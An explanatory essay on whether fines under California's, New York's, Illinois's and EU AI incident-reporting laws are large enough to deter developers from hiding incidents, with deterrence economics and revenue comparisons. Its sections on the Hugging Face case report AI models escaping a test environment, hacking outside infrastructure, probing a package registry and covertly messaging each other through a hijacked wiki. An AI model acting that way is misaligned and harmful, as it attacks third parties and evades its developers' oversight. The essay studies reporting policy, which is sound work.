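# Whether Penalties for AI Incident Reporting Failures Are Large Enough to Deter

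## What AI developers must report and what silence can cost them

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when one of those models causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control. California passed such a law in 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies, and the European Union's AI Act also requires reporting. Under all four laws, a company can be fined for a *reporting failure*, which means reporting an incident late, incompletely, falsely or not at all.

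The three states each set a *fixed cap*, a maximum fine per violation that is the same for firms of any size. The highest of these caps is $3 million. The EU sets a *revenue-based fine*, whose maximum is a percentage of the firm's yearly turnover. The largest AI developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so the maximum state fine would be a tiny share of their revenue, while an EU fine could reach hundreds of millions of euros.

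Reporting an incident can hurt a company too, because it can expect questions from regulators, delayed products, lawsuits and lost customers. Penalties are therefore large enough to deter only if a company that finds an incident stands to lose more by hiding it than by reporting it. Some critics of the state laws think the caps are far too low to make hiding the worse choice. Others think reputation and lawsuits matter more than any fine, and some worry that harsher penalties would discourage companies from looking for incidents. All of these arguments depend on details of the statutes, beginning with which events count.

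### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places the reporting duty on every *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

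What a frontier developer must report is a *critical safety incident*. The statute recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
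- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

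Three of the four triggers therefore require an injury, a death or a disaster, and such events tend to have victims and witnesses. Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody outside the company has noticed anything, so it is where a developer can most easily keep quiet and where a penalty for silence matters most.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more. Members of the public can submit reports through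 the same channel, but the Office is only required to review those from developers.

SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public will not see them. From January 2027, the Office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Officials may still share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Filing a report therefore alerts the state but does not by itself alert customers, competitors or potential plaintiffs. The statute contains no clause that protects a reporting company from liability for the incident itself.

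SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model while earning less than $500 million a year breaks the law if it fails to report, but faces no fine under SB 53. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The enacted text has no $10 million tier for graver violations, although some secondary accounts describe one.

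The statute does not say what counts as one "violation," which could affect how many penalties a company faces. The same $1 million ceiling applies to making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and to failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. That framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that hid an incident and then misled the public about it could plausibly face two or three penalties. Even then, the total would stay in the low millions, because the fine does not grow with each day the incident goes unreported.

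### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) borrow most of California's design. Both will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's official listing of its statute, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing on the Illinois act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The size thresholds match California's, and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are the same in substance, according to a comparison by another law firm, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

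New York and Illinois set a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The deadline also starts to run sooner. Under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses only the reasonable-belief test. California's 15 days begin at "discovering" the incident, which the statute doesn't define. A company that drags out its internal investigation can argue in California that it had not yet discovered anything. That argument would be harder to make in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief is enough.

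In New York, developers report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office must consider forwarding the reports to the Attorney General. In Illinois, developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General at the same time, so the official who can sue over a late report receives it directly. Both states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws, and New York's exemption also covers copies the office sends to other parts of government. Yearly anonymised summaries will start in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

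Both acts cap the fine for a reporting failure at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California's act, they apply the fine only to large frontier developers. A company that hides one incident and has never violated the act before faces at most a $1 million fine, however serious the incident was. According to AI Law Wiki, New York's caps were originally $10 million and $30 million, before amendments cut them.

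Under the Illinois act, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement each year naming their owners and contacts, and a company that does not file it can owe $1,000 for every day it is late. Oddly, the act sets no comparable daily penalty for a late incident report.

### The EU AI Act

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities.

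A *serious incident* is the EU's counterpart to the states' critical safety incident. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, summarises the Article 3(49) definition as an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations under EU law, or serious damage to property or the environment. One death is enough, as there is no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold. The EU list has no equivalent of California's deception trigger, so a model that deceives its developer without harming anyone may fall outside it.

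The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI puts numbers on "without undue delay", giving companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the full code. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 which, according to act legal, makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This addresses one reason a company's lawyers might advise silence, but customers or a court could still draw their own conclusions.

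Reports to the AI Office fall under the AI Act's general confidentiality rules. The Commission has confirmed that a particular report exists but withheld its details, even the date the company sent it.

Two limits on the reporting duty have become important in 2026. The Next Web notes that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, which leaves it unclear whether the duty covers a company's internal models. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported a dispute over how to treat a model that breaks out of a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems.

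### The maximum penalties

| Law | In force | Maximum fine for a reporting failure | Who can face the fine | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | State Attorney General |
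| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Fining powers since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission |

The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has wide discretion to set lower fines. It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information or refusing corrective measures, so a company that files a thin or evasive report risks a penalty too.

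Private parties cannot enforce these acts if an attorney general declines to. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right of action, and California allows only its Attorney General to seek the penalty. But none of the three acts removes claims under other law. Someone injured by an AI model can still sue the developer for negligence, for example, and evidence that the company hid the incident may well come up in that case.

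### What federal law adds

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer for Reuters, found no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older rules happen to cover some incidents because of their effects. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Healthcare and financial companies must give notice when personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

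Merken and Scarcella describe two proposals before Congress. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight; its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would cover near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. The other proposal would impose a duty of care and let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describe the review as voluntary.

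A federal reporting rule could replace the state ones in practice. All three state acts let a developer meet its state duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. Illinois will approve a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits comparable to those Illinois requires. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then broke it would also be violating the state act, so the state could still fine it.

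### The Hugging Face incident under each law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said the models included its recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released, DW reported. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion independently and written about it publicly. Its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated.

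A frontier model carried out a real cyberattack on a company with no human directing it, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the local news site Mission Local.

The statute's wording explains that result. It lists an autonomous cyberattack among the ways a model might create a catastrophic risk, but the incident involved no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage, so it did not meet three of the triggers. Only the deception trigger is arguable. It depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI or only escaped, whether the cybersecurity evaluation was "designed to elicit" this kind of escape, and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue the last point either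 way.

In the state's view, California could not have fined OpenAI for saying nothing. New York and Illinois probably couldn't have either, even if their acts had been in force, because those acts use the same triggers. Raising the cap to $10 million or $1 billion would not have changed this. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the law's narrowness and, Pho reports, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

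In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The difference is probably that this incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, points out that this model was a released product available in Europe, so its provider already had reporting duties. However, OpenAI has said that an internal model was chiefly responsible. If that unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it was covered by the research exemption and not by Article 55.

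The threat of a 3% fine is a poor explanation for the notification, because the victim had already found the intrusion and gone public, leaving OpenAI little to hide. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, by Foo for Reuters, also reported that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI by 31 July. The Commission's fining powers began only two days later.

OpenAI's record of reporting less conspicuous incidents is patchier. In May 2026, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode but had received no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*,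 published in September). In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had not filed one. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, and the definition is vague enough to allow that.

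The Commission has since gone beyond talks. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office acted after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The October reports mention no fine, and lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) noted. California had no reporting failure to punish in the Hugging Face case because it had placed that incident below its threshold.

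## How economists work out a fine that deters

Once an incident meets a law's threshold, the size of the fine matters, and economists have a standard way to work out how large it must be. Gary Becker of the University of Chicago gave the method its modern form in a 1968 essay. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. This depends on the gain, the probability of conviction and the punishment. Someone who cares only about averages multiplies the probability by the punishment and compares the result with the gain. A 10% chance of a $90,000 fine and a 50% chance of an $18,000 fine both come to $9,000, so they deter him equally.

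Becker reasoned that police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders respond only to the average fine per offence, a government can therefore cut its enforcement budget and raise fines to match without losing deterrence. At the extreme, it would catch almost no offenders and impose ruinous fines on those it did catch. Becker thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them severely.

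### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

The best-known formula for a fine comes from the law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be four times the harm, or $4,000, so that offenders pay $1,000 on average. Lawyers often call this the multiplier principle, and Polinsky and Shavell trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same reasoning to the courts. In their view, damages beyond compensation ordinarily make sense only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

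This rule is meant to deter only some violations. A factory that gains $5,000 from an act that does $1,000 of harm will carry on and pay the fine, and under this theory it should.

A reporting law is different because the legislature wants to hear about every qualifying incident, including those a company would profit greatly from hiding. That is closer to what Polinsky and Shavell call fault-based liability, where anyone who takes the required step pays nothing. In their example, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the authorities catch one offender in four. A $4,000 fine makes people take the precaution, but so does any fine above $2,800, because a quarter of $2,800 is $700. A larger fine does no damage, since people who comply don't pay it. Craswell (1999) argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that if the legal standard is right and courts never make mistakes, the penalty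 could rise to infinity without deterring anyone too much.

A fine for failing to report must therefore be at least large enough to outweigh what the company saves by keeping quiet, after allowing for the chance that it isn't caught.

A fine based on gain is hard to set because the company knows how much it saves by not reporting, while the legislature has to guess. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, show that even a small underestimate can stop such a fine from deterring. If an offender gains $1,000 from an act and is fined $950 because the authorities underestimated the gain, the offender still profits by $50 and will commit the act, whether it causes $2,000 or $200,000 in harm. They also calculated the effect of errors for a hypothetical million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. Errors of up to $1 in measuring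 gains and harms reduced social welfare by 32% when liability was based on gain and by less than 1% when it was based on harm.

A legislature that sets a fine at its best estimate of the minimum needed to deter will fail to deter about as often as that estimate is too low. A fine based on harm usually leaves more room for error, but the harm from not reporting an AI incident is no easier to estimate. Much of that harm might come from another developer making the same mistake a few months later because nobody had warned it.

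### The condition for reporting

A simple model shows how the quantities are related, though it leaves out much that matters in practice.

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that the law clearly requires it to report. If it reports, it loses K, the *cost of exposure*: scrutiny, delay, repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. Lawsuits can be a large part of K. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes evidence from cyber insurance that firms conceal the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

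If the developer stays silent, there is a probability q, the *odds of being caught*, that someone discovers the incident and the authorities punish the silence. The company then loses K anyway, because the incident is now known. On top of that it pays F, the *fine for silence*, and suffers L, the *concealment loss*, which is the further damage to its reputation and its position in court from having hidden something. With probability 1 − q it loses nothing. On average, silence costs q(K + F + L), so a company that wants to minimise its losses reports when

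K ≤ q(K + F + L).

Dividing both sides by q gives K/q ≤ K + F + L. Subtracting K and L from both sides leaves the fine by itself:

F ≥ K(1 − q)/q − L.

The fraction (1 − q)/q is the odds against being caught. It is 1 when q = 0.5 and 9 when q = 0.1. If exposure costs the company $10 million and there is no concealment loss, the fine must be at least $10 million when q = 0.5 and $90 million when q = 0.1.

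| Odds of being caught (q) | Odds against, (1 − q)/q | Smallest fine that works, with K = 10 and L = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 990 |

The required fine rises steeply as detection gets worse. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts it from 90 to 40, so a regulator gains more by doubling its chance of finding hidden incidents than by doubling the fine. Detection is also central in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), which simulated AI companies racing each other under private regulators, with a forced slowdown as the punishment for unsafe work. In some conditions, the companies worked safely only if the regulator was good enough at catching those that didn't. But good detection costs money, and in the model, paying regulators only for the violations they caught was a poor way to get it.

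Each extra dollar of K also raises the required fine by (1 − q)/q dollars, which is one dollar at q = 0.5 and nine dollars at q = 0.1. A penalty for the incident itself gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it also raises K, which gives them more reason to hide the incidents they fail to prevent. Suppose a legislature adds a penalty of 5, payable whenever the incident comes to light, so that K rises from 10 to 15. At q = 0.1, the fine for silence now has to be 135 instead of 90. If the legislature leaves it at 90, a company that would have reported will now keep quiet.

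Each dollar of L, by contrast, reduces the necessary fine by exactly one dollar. With K = 10 and q = 0.1, a concealment loss of 30 reduces the necessary fine to 60, and a loss of 90 makes a fine unnecessary. Much of the disagreement over the AI laws is about the size of these quantities. People who think the caps are far too low tend to believe that K is large and q is small, while those who expect reputation and lawsuits to deter concealment believe that L is large.

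The condition does not include the company's size. A big firm needs a bigger fine only if it has more to lose from exposure, a smaller chance of being caught or a smaller concealment loss. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about punitive damages in a *Philip Morris v. Williams* brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that a company's wealth should not affect the award, because damages equal to the harm caused give large and small companies alike reason to take precautions. For AI developers, though, K probably grows with the business, because a delayed product costs more when more customers are waiting for it.

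F is the fine a company expects to pay if caught, which may be well below the statutory cap. California's penalty, for instance, depends on the severity of the violation, and cases often settle. Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements weaken deterrence, since defendants agree to them only when they expect to be better off than at trial.

The other detail is that q combines the chance of discovery with the chance of punishment. An incident might come out without the state fining the company for its silence, and the company would still lose K and L. If there is a 50% chance of discovery and then a 50% chance of a fine, the model above would use q = 0.25 and require a fine of 30. Treating the two steps separately lowers the required fine to 20, because the company has a 50% chance of losing K and L rather than a 25% chance. The simple condition therefore overstates the necessary fine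 where discovery is common but enforcement is weak.

### Charging less to those who report

Instead of raising the penalty for failing to report, a government can lower the penalty for offenders who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how far the government can lower it without encouraging the conduct it wants to prevent. In the paper's model, an offender who confesses pays a sanction r. One who says nothing pays a larger sanction s, but only if the authorities examine him, which happens with probability p. He confesses if r is no more than p times s. The paper therefore sets r equal to p times s, so that an offender pays the same on average whether or not he confesses.

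In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so an offender who stays silent expects to pay $100. Offenders will report themselves if doing so reduces the fine to $99. This lowers the expected fine by only $1, so it leads to hardly any extra offences. The authorities no longer have to investigate the people who confess, and those people pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine. Kaplow and Shavell add that early word of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage. Early warning is probably the main benefit of self-reporting for AI incidents.

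The same idea can be added to the reporting condition. Suppose the government can take D off the cost of exposure, but only for companies that report. The company now compares K − D with q(K + F + L), and the smallest fine that deters silence becomes (K − D)/q − K − L. With K = 10, q = 0.1 and no concealment loss, each dollar of discount lowers the required fine by ten dollars, so a discount of 5 brings it down from 90 to 40. A discount of 9 removes the need for a fine, because reporting then costs 1, the same as the average cost of silence.

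AI regulators can't use much of this because they can't waive most of K. Kaplow and Shavell assumed that the authority sets every sanction the offender faces. A state can waive its own penalties and keep reports out of the public record, as California, New York and Illinois do, but it can't make customers stay. It could shield reporting companies from liability for the incident, but injured people would then bear their own losses.

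A fine for not reporting also affects how hard companies try to prevent incidents. In the model, a company that has an incident either reports it or hides it, whichever is cheaper. With K = 10, q = 0.1 and neither a fine nor a concealment loss, the company hides the incident, which costs it 1 on average. If the fine is raised to 90, the company reports and pays 10, so it has ten times as much reason to avoid the next incident. Raising the fine further doesn't strengthen that incentive, because a company that reports never pays the fine.

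Kaplow and Shavell recognised that many offenders don't report themselves. They thought the discount for confessing was often too small. Some offenders underestimate the sanction or don't realise what they have done, like a factory that uses a chemical without knowing the law restricts it. Others know that their own chance of being caught is unusually low, and this group is the most troublesome for AI laws. If a model deceives its developer on an internal system while a handful of staff are watching, the developer can estimate q for that incident much better than any legislature could. A fine based on the average incident will be too small for the incidents that are least likely to be discovered.

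Laws in other fields also set separate penalties for failing to report. Kaplow and Shavell cite the US law on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring a fine or imprisonment, apart from any penalty for the release itself. The AI acts have the same basic design but do not include prison terms.

### Risk, and who bears it

The condition treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10, but most people don't. Someone who dislikes risk would rather pay the 10, so a smaller fine would persuade them to report. Becker showed that such people respond more to a harsher punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance. His evidence on serious crimes in US states suggested that most offenders enjoyed risk. Nobody knows whether AI developers do too. A cautious board would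 rather avoid a scandal, but a company that thinks a six-month delay would make it lose the lead might well prefer to gamble.

In either case, deterrence depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be fined. Polinsky and Shavell note that people may take a year or more to notice that enforcement has become stricter, and until they do, the extra spending on it deters nobody. Reporting laws for AI are so new that companies have almost no record of enforcement on which to base an estimate.

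An employee's incentives can also differ from the company's. The decision to tell the lawyers about an odd episode may fall to a manager whose bonus depends on next month's launch and who could be working somewhere else by the time anyone finds out. For that manager, K is large and q is small, even if the company would do better to report.

In the simplest theory, it doesn't matter whether the fine falls on the company or its staff, because a company facing a fine will write contracts that pass the incentive on to its employees. Polinsky and Shavell point out that cutting an employee's pay or dismissing them may not be enough to stop them from, say, rigging bids. They see a role for personal criminal liability in such cases. Pommey (2026), an economist at Tor Vergata University of Rome, likewise finds that when the people inside a firm can't afford the penalties, it matters which of them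 the regulator targets. Leniency for companies can make this problem worse. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes that reduce a firm's sanctions if it reports a crime often shield the employees involved as well, while schemes that reward employees for reporting are rare.

State fines for AI reporting failures fall on the developer. Their effect on a manager with a bonus at stake depends on the company's own rules, such as who can escalate an incident and what happens to someone who doesn't.

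### Companies that cannot pay

A fine cannot take more than a company has, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this limit weakens deterrence. A person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never pay for most of it. In Shavell's model, people with few enough assets take no care under strict liability, where they are liable for any harm they cause, regardless of fault. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because taking proper care frees them from liability entirely.

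The cap on what a company can lose limits when a fine can satisfy the reporting condition. With K = 10 and q = 0.1, the required fine of 90 works only if the company has at least 100 to lose. If a company has assets of 50 and an incident would bring claims of 60, reporting costs it all 50. Silence costs it 50 only if it is caught, and the claims would then leave nothing to pay the fine. Silence is therefore cheaper on average whenever q is below 1, however large the fine.

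This is not a problem for the current state fines in ordinary cases, because they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can generally afford a penalty of $1 million to $3 million. It could become a problem after a catastrophe, when claims might exceed the assets of all but the largest developers. But catastrophes are hard to hide, so q would be close to 1 and the company would have little to gain from trying to hide one.

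Shavell discusses insurance as a partial remedy, and a later article, Shavell (2005), examines requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance before they engage in a risky activity. Insurance makes companies pay for more of the risk they create, but it also weakens their incentive to be careful unless the insurer can observe their care and charge accordingly. An insurer with a right to inspect an AI developer's incident logs might also raise q.

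### Uncertain law

The analysis so far assumes that the company knows for certain its incident was reportable. That can be unrealistic. In the Hugging Face episode, lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident met California's deception trigger. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of legal mistake weaken deterrence. Clearing a guilty party lowers the expected cost of breaking the law, and punishing an innocent one lowers the benefit of obeying it. With a $4,000 fine and a 25% chance of detection, breaking the law adds $1,000 to what a person expects to pay if courts make no mistakes. If courts wrongly clear 20% of the guilty and wrongly punish 10% of the innocent, it adds only $700.

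A company that is unsure whether an incident must be reported can protect itself by reporting it anyway. If K is small for incidents of that kind, a heavy fine will lead companies to file many reports about things that hardly matter, which the regulator's staff must then read. If K is large, the company will more likely pay for a legal opinion that the event falls outside the definition.

### Companies that obey because it is the law

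Many people comply with a law without calculating whether it pays. Becker allowed for this by including "law-abidingness" among the factors that affect the number of offences. *Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by Robert Cooter, gives it more weight. According to a summary by Living Economics, an educational website, Cooter argues that most people will obey a reasonable legal standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so setting the right standard may matter more than the size of the penalty.

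In the model, even a modest reluctance to break the law greatly reduces the fine needed to deter. Suppose a company's managers would give up 5 to avoid deliberately concealing an incident. They would feel this distaste whether or not anyone caught them, so it has the same effect as a discount of 5 for reporting. With K = 10 and q = 0.1, it cuts the required fine from 90 to 40. The effect is much weaker when K is very large, as it might be if a report would stop a major product, and weaker still if the managers can persuade themselves that the law doesn't cover the case.

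Large companies also have compliance departments whose job is to follow the rules, usually without consulting a formula about q. For them, a $1 million fine may work mainly as a sign that the duty is serious. That is a reasonable argument for having some fine, but it is little help in deciding how large the fine should be.

### Why enormous fines have costs

If every company reported every incident, the fine for not reporting could be any size, because nobody would pay it. Kaplow and Shavell reach this result in their basic model, where the best sanction for failing to report is the largest one feasible. But a very large fine stops being harmless once courts make mistakes. Craswell's point about infinite penalties holds only when people who comply can be sure of paying nothing. If they can't be sure, each increase in the penalty pushes them to take more precautions, and past some point the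 burden of the precautions outweighs their benefit. A developer might have lawyers attend every test, or drop a useful line of research because it produces too many ambiguous results.

If every failure draws the maximum fine, a company that has already hidden a minor incident has no reason to be honest about a major one. Polinsky and Shavell call the incentive to choose the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*, and it requires fines below the cap for smaller failures. They also show that when ordinary penalties are too weak, charging repeat offenders more gives people an additional reason to avoid a first conviction. That reasoning supports the step from $1 million to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

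Collecting a fine costs money, and companies are likely to fight harder when more is at stake. Polinsky and Shavell's formula adds the state's cost of imposing the fine to the fine, so if that cost is $500, the $4,000 fine in their example becomes $4,500. Costly enforcement is therefore a reason for a higher fine. But an attorney general with a small budget may prefer not to spend it on a long case against a company with excellent lawyers, and that would reduce q.

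Excessive penalties can also harm the wider economy. Calandrillo (2012), writing on punitive damages in US law, supports extra damages where wrongdoers have escaped liability before, but warns that enormous awards based on moral outrage can deter too much and raise prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of AI providers and the firms that use their models, finds that fines and audits increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which may slow adoption. Neither source studies reporting fines, and a fine that companies can avoid by filing a short statement should do less damage than one they can't avoid.

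The drawback of a higher fine that is most specific to reporting is that it may lower q. The model has treated the odds of being caught as fixed, but a company has some control over them, for example by choosing how much to write down and how closely to investigate. Take K = 10 and q = 0.1 again, where a fine of 90 is just enough. If a cautious legislature doubles the fine to 180, and the company responds by keeping fewer records so that q falls to 0.05, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile rises to 190, and 180 is too low.

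## The case that fixed caps are too small

The simplest objection to the state fines is that the targeted companies would barely notice them. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay on SB 53, warns that $1 million per violation "may prove trivial" compared with the revenues and market values of the companies the act covers. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, wrote in 2025 that the fines "pale next to the value of AI companies and their yearly earnings". It put the combined market value of the five Bay Area companies SB 53 would cover at nearly $5.7 trillion.

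The Stanford essay adds that only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and that his office has hundreds of other priorities. A low cap may make him even less likely to seek it, because a case against a company with almost unlimited money for lawyers could cost his office more than the $1 million maximum penalty.

By contrast, *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Privacy + Security Insider, calls $1 million per violation "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. Whether it is high depends largely on which company has to pay it.

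### What the largest developers earn

Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion a year at 31 October 2026, a figure that scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. At that pace the company takes in about $154,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine equals about six and a half minutes of revenue. New York and Illinois will be able to fine a company $3 million for a later violation, which equals about twenty minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

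OpenAI's run rate is less certain, with reports ranging from about $50 billion to $70 billion. The figures may differ largely because they are for different dates. Pejic's (2026) Fortune commentary, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as $10 billion and its growth as roughly 50% per quarter. That implies an annual run rate of about $40 billion in mid-August, the middle of the quarter. If growth held steady, the run rate would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September and $64 billion by the end of November.

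Growth may have slowed, though. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, and the same calculation gives it a run rate of $95 billion at the end of October, well above the $81 billion it reported. So the lower half of OpenAI's range is the safer guess. Across the full range, $1 million equals seven and a half to ten and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values the company at $1.3 trillion at that price, while Pejic gives $1.5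 trillion at the lower offer price of $83. The two probably count the shares differently, for instance by including or leaving out staff options. OpenAI is still private, and Pejic gives its latest target valuation as $1.25 trillion. On any of these valuations, $1 million is less than a millionth of either company's value.

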